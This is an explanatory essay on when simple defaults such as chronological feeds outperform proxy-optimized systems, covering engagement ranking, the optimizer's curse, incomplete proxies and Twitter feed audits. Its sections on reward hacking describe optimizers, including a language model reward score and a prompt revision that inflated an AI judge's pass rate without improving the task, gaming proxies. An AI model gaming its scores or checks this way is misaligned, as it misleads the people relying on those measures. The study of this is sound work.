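# When a deliberately unoptimized default is safer than a learned objective

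## Unoptimized defaults, proxies and reflective goals

A social media service can start a user's feed with the newest posts from the accounts the user follows. Or it can predict how likely the user is to click, reply to, share or linger on each available post, and put the posts with the highest predictions on top. Twitter (now X) began with a newest-first feed, as *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) recounts. In 2016 it introduced machine-learned ranking, which also brought in posts from accounts the user did not follow, but it kept a randomized control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on the newest-first feed.

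A default is a simple way of choosing that nobody has tuned to a learned score, such as showing the newest posts first, picking posts at random, or following a fixed rule like "friends before companies". Engagement ranking instead orders posts by predicted reactions. It uses far more information about the user than any of these defaults, and sometimes it serves the user better. But predicted reactions capture only part of what people want from a feed, and a system that optimizes for them hard enough can leave its users worse off than a simple default would.

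### Proxies, true value and policies

The arithmetic of engagement ranking is simple. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gives its usual form:

score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + … + w_hide × P(hide)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight, positive for actions the platform wants and negative for actions such as hiding the post. Managers set the weights by judgement or by randomized tests on users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's version predicted ten kinds of engagement, including spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

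A score of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the true value. The true value is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Arvind Narayanan explains why platforms settle for a proxy in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A company may well want its users to be happy and to come back, but nobody has a good way to trace those outcomes to the choice of one post at one moment, whereas clicks and viewing times can be recorded for every post. Proxies can also be more sophisticated. Eckles points out that established platforms use survey answers as well, and that they typically do not aim simply to maximize short-run engagement.

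Defaults and optimizers are easier to compare when both are described as policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose one of 100 posts must fill the top slot. Newest-first order gives the latest post probability 1 and the others 0. Random selection gives each post probability 1/100. Engagement ranking gives probability 1 to the post with the highest score. A reference policy is one that designers trust enough to keep an optimizer close to it. It can be a default or something much more elaborate, such as the way people ordinarily drive.

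### What people do, what they say and what they endorse

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people choose and learn stated preferences by asking them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites Samuelson (1938) for revealed preference and Kroes and Sheldon (1988) for stated preference. On a social media service, the revealed preferences are the clicks, replies and viewing times. A reflective goal differs from both because it is what a person endorses wanting after thinking about it.

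Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap between what people do and what they want with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, while the guest hopes the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

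Kleinberg and colleagues' model splits the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If the post doesn't appeal to system 1, a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. Session length would be a reasonable guide to value if system 2 made every decision, because the user would leave once the visit stopped being worthwhile. But because system 1 makes some of the decisions, a long session can consist largely of steps the user never weighed. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They acknowledge that one could also describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, so this is a choice about which system's judgment counts. Anyone who uses reflective goals as a standard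 makes the same choice. This doesn't imply that every impulse is harmful, which is why the example includes the salad.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that habit, limited self-control and the pull of provocative material widen the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with. The researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with low-quality posts. Because they excluded people without this gap, the interviews show how young users explain it but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The participants mostly blamed rankings that put engagement ahead of quality.

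The way platforms collect data makes the problem worse. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained their system on completed views instead of thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because views were orders of magnitude more plentiful. The most plentiful signals tend to be those that take the least thought. A viewer may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video that they enjoy in the moment but later regret watching. The platform records only the swipe and the time spent on the video.

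Behaviour also depends on what the feed offers. *Compass* (2026) describes a test of in-feed prompts that asked people to reflect on what they wanted to see. Content matching the "see more" preferences that participants had expressed made up 49.3% of what the prompted group saw, against 20.3% in the comparison group, and 58.7% of their watch time, against 21.0%. Watch time therefore depends partly on the ranking under which it was recorded. (The prompted users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant.) Over longer periods the preferences themselves may shift. If users become easier to predict, a system trained on engagement gets a better score, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* warns that it becomes hard to tell whether the system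 has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has changed them.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems but introduces others, partly because many answers are hasty. PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, asked participants how they would instruct an AI language model to behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) therefore treats the answers as "top of mind" preferences, which are still useful as a sign of what people consider most important.

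People can also be wrong about what drives their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a piece of writing, but urgency had almost no correlation with what they chose. The strongest predictor was the effort a task required, with a correlation of about 0.6, though participants rated it only moderately important. This shows that self-reports predict behaviour badly, but it doesn't show whether the reports or the behaviour are closer to the reflective goal, because the behaviour may itself be impulsive.

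How well people's stated priorities match their choices also depends on how the choices are measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which also uses PRISM, found that people's relative priorities lined up with aggregate profiles of the attributes they rewarded in AI responses, but had on average almost no relation to the text features that researchers had designed to stand in for those attributes. Survey answers can also reflect a wish to look good, which Kim and colleagues tried to reduce by having participants build a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. A survey answer is often better evidence of a reflective goal than a half-second click, but it can miss the goal in all these ways.

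### No default is neutral

The order of a feed matters because people do not read everything in it. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Any ordering therefore determines what most people never see. Narayanan observes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that newest-first order is itself an algorithm, and that there is "no neutral way to design social media".

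Newest-first order favours whoever posts most often. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, model this with a simple proportion. If account l publishes A_l posts in a given period, its chance of filling any one slot is

A_l / (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_M),

where M is the number of accounts in the pool. Take a user who follows one news agency that posts 40 times a day and nine friends who each post once. The agency fills 40/49 of the feed, about 82%. Drawing at random from the same posts gives the agency the same expected share, so these two defaults have the same bias. When Pisani and colleagues fitted their model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, they found that under the platform's own curation visibility rose less than proportionally with posting. On this point the optimized feed was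 the more even-handed one.

American data show that newest-first and ranked feeds can differ greatly. Milli and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from 806 users' feeds, some of them several times. Reuters appeared 532 times in the newest-first feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones, probably because news outlets post more than ordinary accounts do. Elon Musk appeared 151 times in the newest-first feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones. Neither ordering measures true value, so neither shows whether a reader would prefer more Reuters or more Musk.

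A newest-first feed also suits some readers better than others. The Mastodon users interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) valued chronological order most when they checked their feeds often, because it gave them an overview of what had happened while they were away. Some missed having relevant posts at the top. Simple rules are easier to exploit, too. Eckles recalls that during the 2019 Indian general election, groups coordinated their tweets and got dozens of political hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics, which ranks topics by recent popularity.

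Random selection treats every post in the pool alike, but somebody has to define the pool, for example by deciding whether it includes a friend's comment on a stranger's photo or only what friends publish themselves. Eckles argues that TikTok and YouTube have no obvious default ranking. Earlier optimization can also affect the pool. Users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so a newest-first feed of followed accounts inherits some of the ranking's influence, as Milli and colleagues caution about their own baseline.

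The judgements in a fixed rule are its author's. Around 2010 Facebook ordered posts with a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's affinity with the poster, a weight for the type of post, and the post's age. Although the formula used no machine learning, its engineers gave photos more weight than text because they expected photos to be more engaging. That guess stayed in the formula until somebody edited it.

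"Unoptimized" here means only that nothing in the system searches for high scores on a learned proxy. An unoptimized feed can still be biased, dull or easy to spam. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed option that does not use profiling, but leaves open how that option ranks posts. Newest-first order meets the requirement, and a plain popularity ranking seems to meet it too.

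### Comparing an optimizer with its default

Since every default has faults, pointing to the faults of a default or of an optimizer does not decide between them. The useful comparison is between the true value that people get under the optimized policy and the true value they would have got under the default. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) puts this formally. Write J(π, R) for the true reward R that a policy π earns on average. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for a proxy, satisfies

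J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where π_base is the base policy, another name for the reference policy. In the paper's traffic example the proxy is average speed, the true aim is short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sound. Yet a policy optimized for average speed earned less true reward than the human drivers did. A designer in that position, the paper remarks, may do better simply to use the base policy.

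The proxy score does not appear in the inequality, so a rise in engagement alone cannot count in an optimizer's favour. The inequality only compares the optimizer with the default, so a ranked feed that disappoints its users still passes if the newest-first feed disappoints them more, and the same feed might fail against a better default. Nobody observes R directly when R is what people want on reflection, so experiments have to measure something else in its place. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in each feed, so their result is subject to all the weaknesses of survey answers.

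Between the default and full optimization, a designer can let the system optimize a limited distance from a reference policy. A feed might take the 100 newest posts, find the ten with the highest predicted engagement, and show one of those ten at random. That is a small quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better-scoring part of what the reference policy would do. A KL penalty instead subtracts from the proxy score an amount that grows as the system's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. The system imitates the reference policy exactly if no distance is allowed, and is an ordinary optimizer if there is no limit. The right setting depends on the quality of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the method proposed in *Correlated Proxies* as keeping the learned policy close to the reference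 when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true reward.

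## How optimizing a proxy can do worse than not optimizing

A proxy can rank nearly everything a system normally produces in the right order and still give its highest score to the worst output. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows this with a language model that has three possible answers to a prompt. The default is to sample an answer according to the model's own probabilities. An answer's true acceptability is the probability that it is good enough for its purpose. The proxy is a reward score that puts a weight of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on an irrelevant feature that human raters happened to reward.

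| Answer | Probability under the default | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The default has an average acceptability of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. A system that fully optimizes the proxy gives answer 3 every time. Its proxy score is 0.64, compared with the default's average of 0.552, but its acceptability is only 0.4.

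The proxy correctly ranks answers 1 and 2, which make up 98% of what the model produces. Choosing by score between just those two would raise acceptability to 0.9. A small change in the weights would also prevent the failure. If acceptability had a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.6, answer 1 would score 0.634 and answer 3 would score 0.628, so full optimization would yield 0.9 instead of 0.4. A designer who can't determine the weights that precisely doesn't know whether full optimization will do much better or much worse than the default.

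### Random error and the optimizer's curse

Answer 3 gets its high score from a systematic error. Purely random errors do less damage. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be picked when its error is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, the same as from picking at random.

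If the options differ, selecting by estimate helps. Take two options worth 1 and 0, with the same kind of error. The better one has the higher estimate about 76% of the time, so the chooser gets 0.76 on average, against 0.50 from a random pick. The winning estimate averages 1.20, which leaves a disappointment of 0.44. (Disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the original paper, confirm.)

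If the proxy's errors are independent and all come from the same distribution, the option with the highest proxy score has, on average, at least as much true value as one picked uniformly at random, however many options there are. Suppose a worse option wins because its error is higher than a better option's. Swapping the two errors gives an equally likely case in which the better option wins. The better of any two options is therefore at least as likely to win. Heavy-tailed errors can wipe out nearly all of the gain over a random pick, but they can't turn it into a loss under these conditions.

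*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments after an experiment, distinguishes the winner's curse from regret. The winner's curse is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Regret is the true value lost by not picking the best treatment, so it is zero whenever the best treatment wins, however inflated its estimate. But an inflated estimate costs money if the chooser pays in proportion to it, as bidders do. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the mean winning bid was $10.01.

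Somebody deciding whether to replace a default can be misled by a predicted improvement, which can be large even when the real one is zero. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions that *Management Science* had published over the past decade. All but two evaluated their policies with a method whose estimates the winner's curse inflates. The usual justifications for the method, such as accurate models, randomly assigned treatments and split samples, don't remove the problem even in combination.

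Picking the option with the highest score can do worse than picking at random if random errors are larger for some options than for others. For example, there might be ten options worth 1, all measured exactly, and ten worth 0, measured without bias but with a standard error of 2. At least one of the ten noisy scores exceeds 1 about 97.5% of the time, so picking the highest score yields 0.025 on average, while a random pick yields 0.5. The worse options usually win here only because they are measured less precisely. Biases that differ between options have a similar effect because, as *Decision System Engineering* notes, which option wins then depends partly on which has the most favourable bias.

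### Outputs that the proxy overrates

Some errors are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every true reward gives a proxy that is wrong everywhere but ranks all outputs correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimization moves toward. Wahi compares two proxies for a system with five possible outputs:

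| Output | Probability under the default | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The default earns an average true reward of 0.3085. Proxy A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but scores the two rare ones far too high. As the system optimizes proxy A harder, true reward first rises to about 0.67, because output c replaces outputs a and b, and then falls as d and e become more common. True reward is 0.398 at the strongest setting in Wahi's main calculation, and a system that produced only output e would earn 0.1. Proxy B scores the most common output too high, even though that output is worthless, and optimizing proxy B lowers true reward from the start. Stopping optimization early would therefore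 prevent the loss with proxy A but not with proxy B.

But the flaw in proxy B is much easier to find. Anyone who inspects a handful of ordinary outputs will see worthless ones with scores of 0.90. With proxy A, a random sample of 100 outputs would contain no example of output e about 61% of the time. Checking a proxy against a system's normal behaviour therefore reveals little about the outputs that strong optimization will select.

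A proxy can also rise while true value doesn't change. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automatic revision to a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, stayed the same.

Even a small error in the proxy can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate one, much as people earn money to spend it. After reaching the valuable goal, the agent spends a very long time back in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate goal, the agent gets a higher average score by staying there forever. The optimized agent therefore never reaches the valuable goal, even though the proxy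 gives that goal a far larger reward.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

A proxy that measures its own components perfectly can still cause harm if it omits others and resources are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by L attributes that people care about, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Their model has four main assumptions:

- True utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
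- Resources limit what is possible. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them. The optimizer moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. The optimizer could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have settled.

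Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system with four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being). True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the chronological ranking has values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. At that point, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for a much larger gain in revenue. If the optimizer shifts resources evenly, utility rises to 20 when all four values reach 5. After that, each further gain in revenue and engagement quality is smaller than the resulting loss in diversity and well-being. If no attribute can fall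 below zero, the optimizer finishes at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

That is worse than the newest-first feed, but only because the newest-first feed was fairly good. The fully optimized feed easily beats a default with the values 1, 1, 3 and 3, which total 8.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which utility can fall without limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and reach at least that level must be compact. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must make it either infeasible or undesirable. When this holds, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for this kind of guarantee.

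The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the theorem with two goods, x and y. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. However low y falls, x stays below log₂ 20, or about 4.32. If y can drop to −10, fully optimizing the proxy gives a true utility of about −5.7. If y can drop to −100, it gives about −95.7. The optimizer keeps lowering y for ever smaller gains in x until y reaches its lower bound.

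Neth sets the lower bound at zero, so full optimization ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they both start at 2. Neth objects that the theorem covers only the case where the bounds are low enough, which they may not be in practice. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a floor, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

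Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes directly with the starting point. It holds when some good omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and its fall to that minimum would leave the world worse off than it is now, whatever else improved. The point x = y = 3 meets this condition, but x = y = 2 doesn't. When Actual Balance holds, full optimization leaves the world worse off than at the start. This condition seems more useful for choosing between a default and an optimizer, because it depends on how good the default already is. However, it describes only the end of the process and doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

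Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an overseer who can switch the optimizer off. If nothing is known about the route the optimizer takes, the overseer can't guarantee any gain, and the safest policy is to switch it off at once. The optimizer might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny rise in the proxy. But if the optimizer wastes nothing and the proxy includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, any small enough step that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as happens at first in the recommender example.

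### Reward hacking and what correlation guarantees

In *Correlated Proxies*, the inequality for reward hacking, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), comes with a condition on the proxy: its score must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Sample states and actions from the reference policy, and let R̃ be the score and R the true reward. The score counts as an r-correlated proxy if

r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ_R̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] > 0,

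where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy.

The condition excludes cases that the term shouldn't cover. For example, maximizing the negative of the true reward would turn out badly, but nobody would call that score a proxy. Under an older definition by Skalse and co-authors, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no real proxy is.

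In the three-answer example, the correlation under the default is 0.88 and full optimization lowers acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4, so this is reward hacking. Wahi's proxy A has a correlation of about 0.93. At the strongest setting in the main calculation, the system had lost much of its earlier gain, but its true reward of 0.398 was still above the default's 0.3085, so it had optimized too hard without reward hacking. Proxy B has a correlation of about −0.43, so it doesn't qualify as a proxy under the definition, and optimizing it isn't reward hacking even though the default is clearly better. When choosing between a default and an optimizer, whether optimization lowers true reward below the default's matters more than whether it counts as reward hacking.

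A positive correlation does guarantee something about small changes. In a one-step choice, let pᵢ be the default probability of answer i, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score. Raise or lower each probability slightly in line with the score:

new pᵢ = pᵢ × [1 + ε(rᵢ − r̄)]

The average true value then changes by exactly ε times the covariance between score and true value, so it rises whenever the two are positively correlated. With ε = 1, acceptability in the three-answer example rises from 0.743 to 0.753. Answer 3 becomes slightly more likely too, but the shift from answer 2 to answer 1 outweighs it. For larger changes, *Correlated Proxies* proves only a lower bound on true reward that weakens with distance from the reference policy, and finds that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

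A proxy's correlation with the true objective guarantees very little about behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. In the paper's traffic simulation, cars that had learned to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so ordinary driving contained almost no evidence of how badly average speed measures traffic flow when cars block the ramps.

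The three-answer example shows how misleading the correlation can be. If answer 3 were a hundred times rarer, with a probability of 0.0002, the correlation would rise from 0.88 to 0.999, but full optimization would still select answer 3. If the default instead gave each answer a probability of one third, the correlation would be exactly zero, even though the scores and acceptabilities would be unchanged. Even that uniform default has an average acceptability of 0.633, compared with 0.4 under full optimization.

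## Chronological order and engagement ranking compared by what users say they want

Twitter found in its own randomized experiments that people spend more time on the service when it ranks their feed than when it shows the newest posts first. Milli and colleagues tested whether users would also say they wanted the posts the ranking algorithm selected.

Their audit ran for two weeks in February 2023, and the results appeared in a journal in 2025. The 806 participants lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reading the posts early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten posts that newest-first order would have shown. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds. Participants then rated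 the posts from both feeds one by one, mixed together in random order. Many took part more than once, so the audit covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

For each post, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether the post was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it attacked the opposing side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" this one. The researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1.

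### Ratings of ranked and newest-first posts

Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, averaging 0.55 rather than 0.35 on the survey's scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry). The difference is 0.47 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the spread between users in the average score of their newest-first feeds. The share of posts hostile to the opposing political side was also higher, at 11.6% rather than 8.5% (0.24 SD). Ranked posts left readers feeling slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. Ratings by the language model GPT-4 also showed more anger and hostility in the ranked feed, so the participants' own politics probably don't explain the pattern.

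People might still want angry posts. Overall, users rated the ranked posts slightly higher than the newest-first ones, by 0.06 SD, or about 0.02 points on a scale from −1 to 1. But they rated ranked political posts lower than newest-first political posts, by 0.18 SD. The shares of posts that users wanted, from Milli and colleagues' supplement, show how small both differences are:

| | Newest-first | Ranked |
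|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The chronological default therefore did better only on political posts. The ranked feed did better overall, and because the two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, it must have done better on the other posts. About 30% of feeds contained no political posts. Even among political posts, the default showed only about one fewer unwanted post in every 17.

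Newest-first order also showed left-leaning users a smaller share of right-leaning posts. These made up 8% of the political posts in their newest-first feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21% in both.

The ranked feed may not have been purely an engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues note that during the study the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Elon Musk's posts, which Musk denied. His posts filled about 8% of the ranked slots in the audit. If the report was right, some of the posts users rated were ranked highly because of a company decision rather than predicted engagement.

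The survey question has biases. Someone who enjoys furious political posts may not admit it, and the ranked feed contained more of them, so the wish to look good would favour the default. Rating posts one at a time would also favour it, because a reader can want posts like a given headline without wanting six of them in a row, which newest-first order can produce when a news agency posts often. On the other hand, the question doesn't account for the default's freshness. The median newest-first post was about an hour and a half old, and the median ranked post was about 15 hours old.

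The audit also covers only one point in time, after ranking had shaped people's follow lists for years. If authors have also learned to write angrier posts because ranking rewards them, both feeds contain more anger than they otherwise would, and the comparison understates the effect of ranking. Ratings of ten posts cannot show how users would feel after weeks on a different feed; measuring that would take a field experiment. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

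### A third feed, built from the ratings

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to construct a hypothetical feed based on stated preferences. For each user, they pooled the posts from both feeds, just under 20 after removing duplicates, and kept the ten with the highest ratings, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from the rating of any post that attacked the opposing political side. Because the ratings were whole numbers, this deduction in effect only broke ties. The table shows how much each feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

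| | Engagement ranking | Users' ratings | Ratings with hostility deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The feed built from ratings was much less angry, hostile and partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, and it made readers happier. It was still slightly angrier and more hostile than the newest-first feed. This may be partly because it drew on a small pool of candidates, about half of which engagement ranking had selected.

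The gain in the last row is large mostly because the same answers were used to select the posts and to grade them. A platform would have to predict those answers for posts nobody had rated yet, and its errors would reduce the gain.

The feed built from ratings also contained a larger share of posts from the user's own side than either of the other two feeds. It was less hostile than the ranked feed almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political posts, against 34% in the ranked feed. The hostility deduction cut that figure to 17%, and Milli and colleagues report that it also avoided favoring the user's own side. The feed with this deduction beat the newest-first default on these measures, though only in a pool of fewer than 20 posts whose ratings the researchers already knew. A real platform has a far larger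 pool, which may include more of the civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

Whether people say they want a one-sided feed may depend on how researchers ask. When 20 young adults in a study by Kim and colleagues built a news feed for an invented person, they prioritized diversity as well as accuracy and found the result more satisfying than a feed that maximized engagement. But they were judging their own work, and people may prescribe more variety for others than they want themselves. Newer systems build feeds from users' stated wishes. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred an interview-based feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29%.

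### A week on each feed

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 243 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2023 as they used each feed, instead of asking them to rate posts from it. In the first week, a browser extension only recorded the posts that users loaded. In the second, it locked each user's home page to either the ranked or the newest-first feed, chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other.

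News sources were more extreme and more like-minded in the newest-first feed than in the ranked feed, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They measured like-mindedness by multiplying a user's ideology, from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative), by a rating of the news outlet's bias, from −42 to +42. For an extremely liberal user, a link to the *New York Times*, rated −8.13, scores (−3) × (−8.13) = 24.39. Average scores were 2.82 points higher in the newest-first week, and the outlets were about 1.2 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 42. The reliability of the outlets didn't differ significantly. The ranked feed showed much less news, with links to news outlets in 0.94% of posts, compared with 3.26% in the newest-first week.

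This finding is compatible with Milli and colleagues' result on hostility. Wang and colleagues rated outlets rather than individual posts, so a furious political comment without a news link didn't count in their measures. Milli and colleagues' participants judged every political post they saw. A ranked feed can contain more hostile comments even if its few news links come from more moderate outlets. Twitter may also have changed its ranking between February and the end of the year.

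Users loaded about 700 more posts in the ranked week than in the newest-first week, and they liked, shared or commented on about 20 more. Their average satisfaction with the platform did not differ significantly, at 3.21 on a five-point scale in the ranked week and 3.23 in the newest-first week. A week may be too short to change people's opinion of a service they already know well. The home feed is also only part of that service, since two thirds of the posts users loaded in the first week came from elsewhere on the platform, such as profile pages.

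Users were more satisfied in the first week, at 3.38, when they could choose their feed. That week, 43% of them saw posts from both feeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that people disliked losing the choice. That is plausible, but the week with a choice always came first, so growing tired of the study could also have lowered the later scores.

Users' other opinions barely changed. They could tell roughly how biased the news in their own feeds was, but their trust in that news and how credible they found it didn't differ between the two feeds. Users who saw more reliable news even rated its credibility slightly lower. Users' perceptions of a feed are therefore weak evidence about the quality of its content.

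### Learning from automatic behaviour

Why would a system that predicts behaviour so well misjudge what people want? Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that the error depends on how automatic the behaviour is. They study one kind of error, favouring people from one's own group. In their model, a user who would get utility u from a post clicks on it with probability

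P(click) = e^(u(1 − b·g)) / (1 + e^(u(1 − b·g))),

where g is 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger when people act quickly. Take a post with u = 2. If its author belongs to the user's own group, the click probability is 88%. If the author belongs to another group, it is 86% when b = 0.1 and 73% when b = 0.5. The user would value the post equally in all three cases, but a system that learns from clicks ranks it lower when the author is an outsider, and lower still when its data come from hurried clicks.

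The researchers tested this in a laboratory experiment with 981 people, who each chose four films from recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned the strangers' names, which signalled race and gender. In one condition, meant to hurry people, participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. In the other, they had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others. A recommender system trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, compared with about one position higher for a system trained on the unhurried choices.

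A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. The participants' preference for their own group was not statistically significant in either condition, and it was slightly smaller among those who were hurried (0.5 points against 0.8). The recommender systems trained on their choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 positions with hurried data and 1.9 with unhurried data. Agan and colleagues explain that a system predicts from averages over similar choices. Averaging removes much of the individual variation, so a small difference in clicks can become a clear difference in rank. This explains how bias can appear in a ranking when it is hard to detect in the choices, but not why the bias was larger with hurried data.

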